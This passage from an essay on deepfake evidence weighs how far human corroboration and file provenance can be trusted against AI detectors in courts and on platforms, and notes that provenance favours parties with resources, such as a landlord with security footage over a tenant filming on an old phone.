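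Human corroboration has a better record in the cases described so far. National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* argues that existing rules are sound and that judges mainly need training in what AI can fabricate and detect. In *Flett* and *Mendones*, judges decided by comparing recordings with other facts or by looking closely. Personal questions and follow-up calls have also exposed some deepfake frauds. Because somebody noticed a problem in each of these cases, they can't show how often judges accept a good fake that fits the other evidence.

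Relying on corroboration and provenance also favours people with resources. Brinsa objects to relying on a file's history mainly because somebody owns that history, often a camera maker, a platform or a cloud service. A tenant who films a landlord on an old phone may have no signed record and no second witness, while the landlord's security system keeps the original footage and a log of who has opened it.

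A court with a single disputed exhibit can reasonably look first for the original file and independent evidence, and give an untested detector little weight. A platform that screens millions of uploads can't look for witnesses to each one, so it has more reason to test its detector against attacks before relying on the scores.
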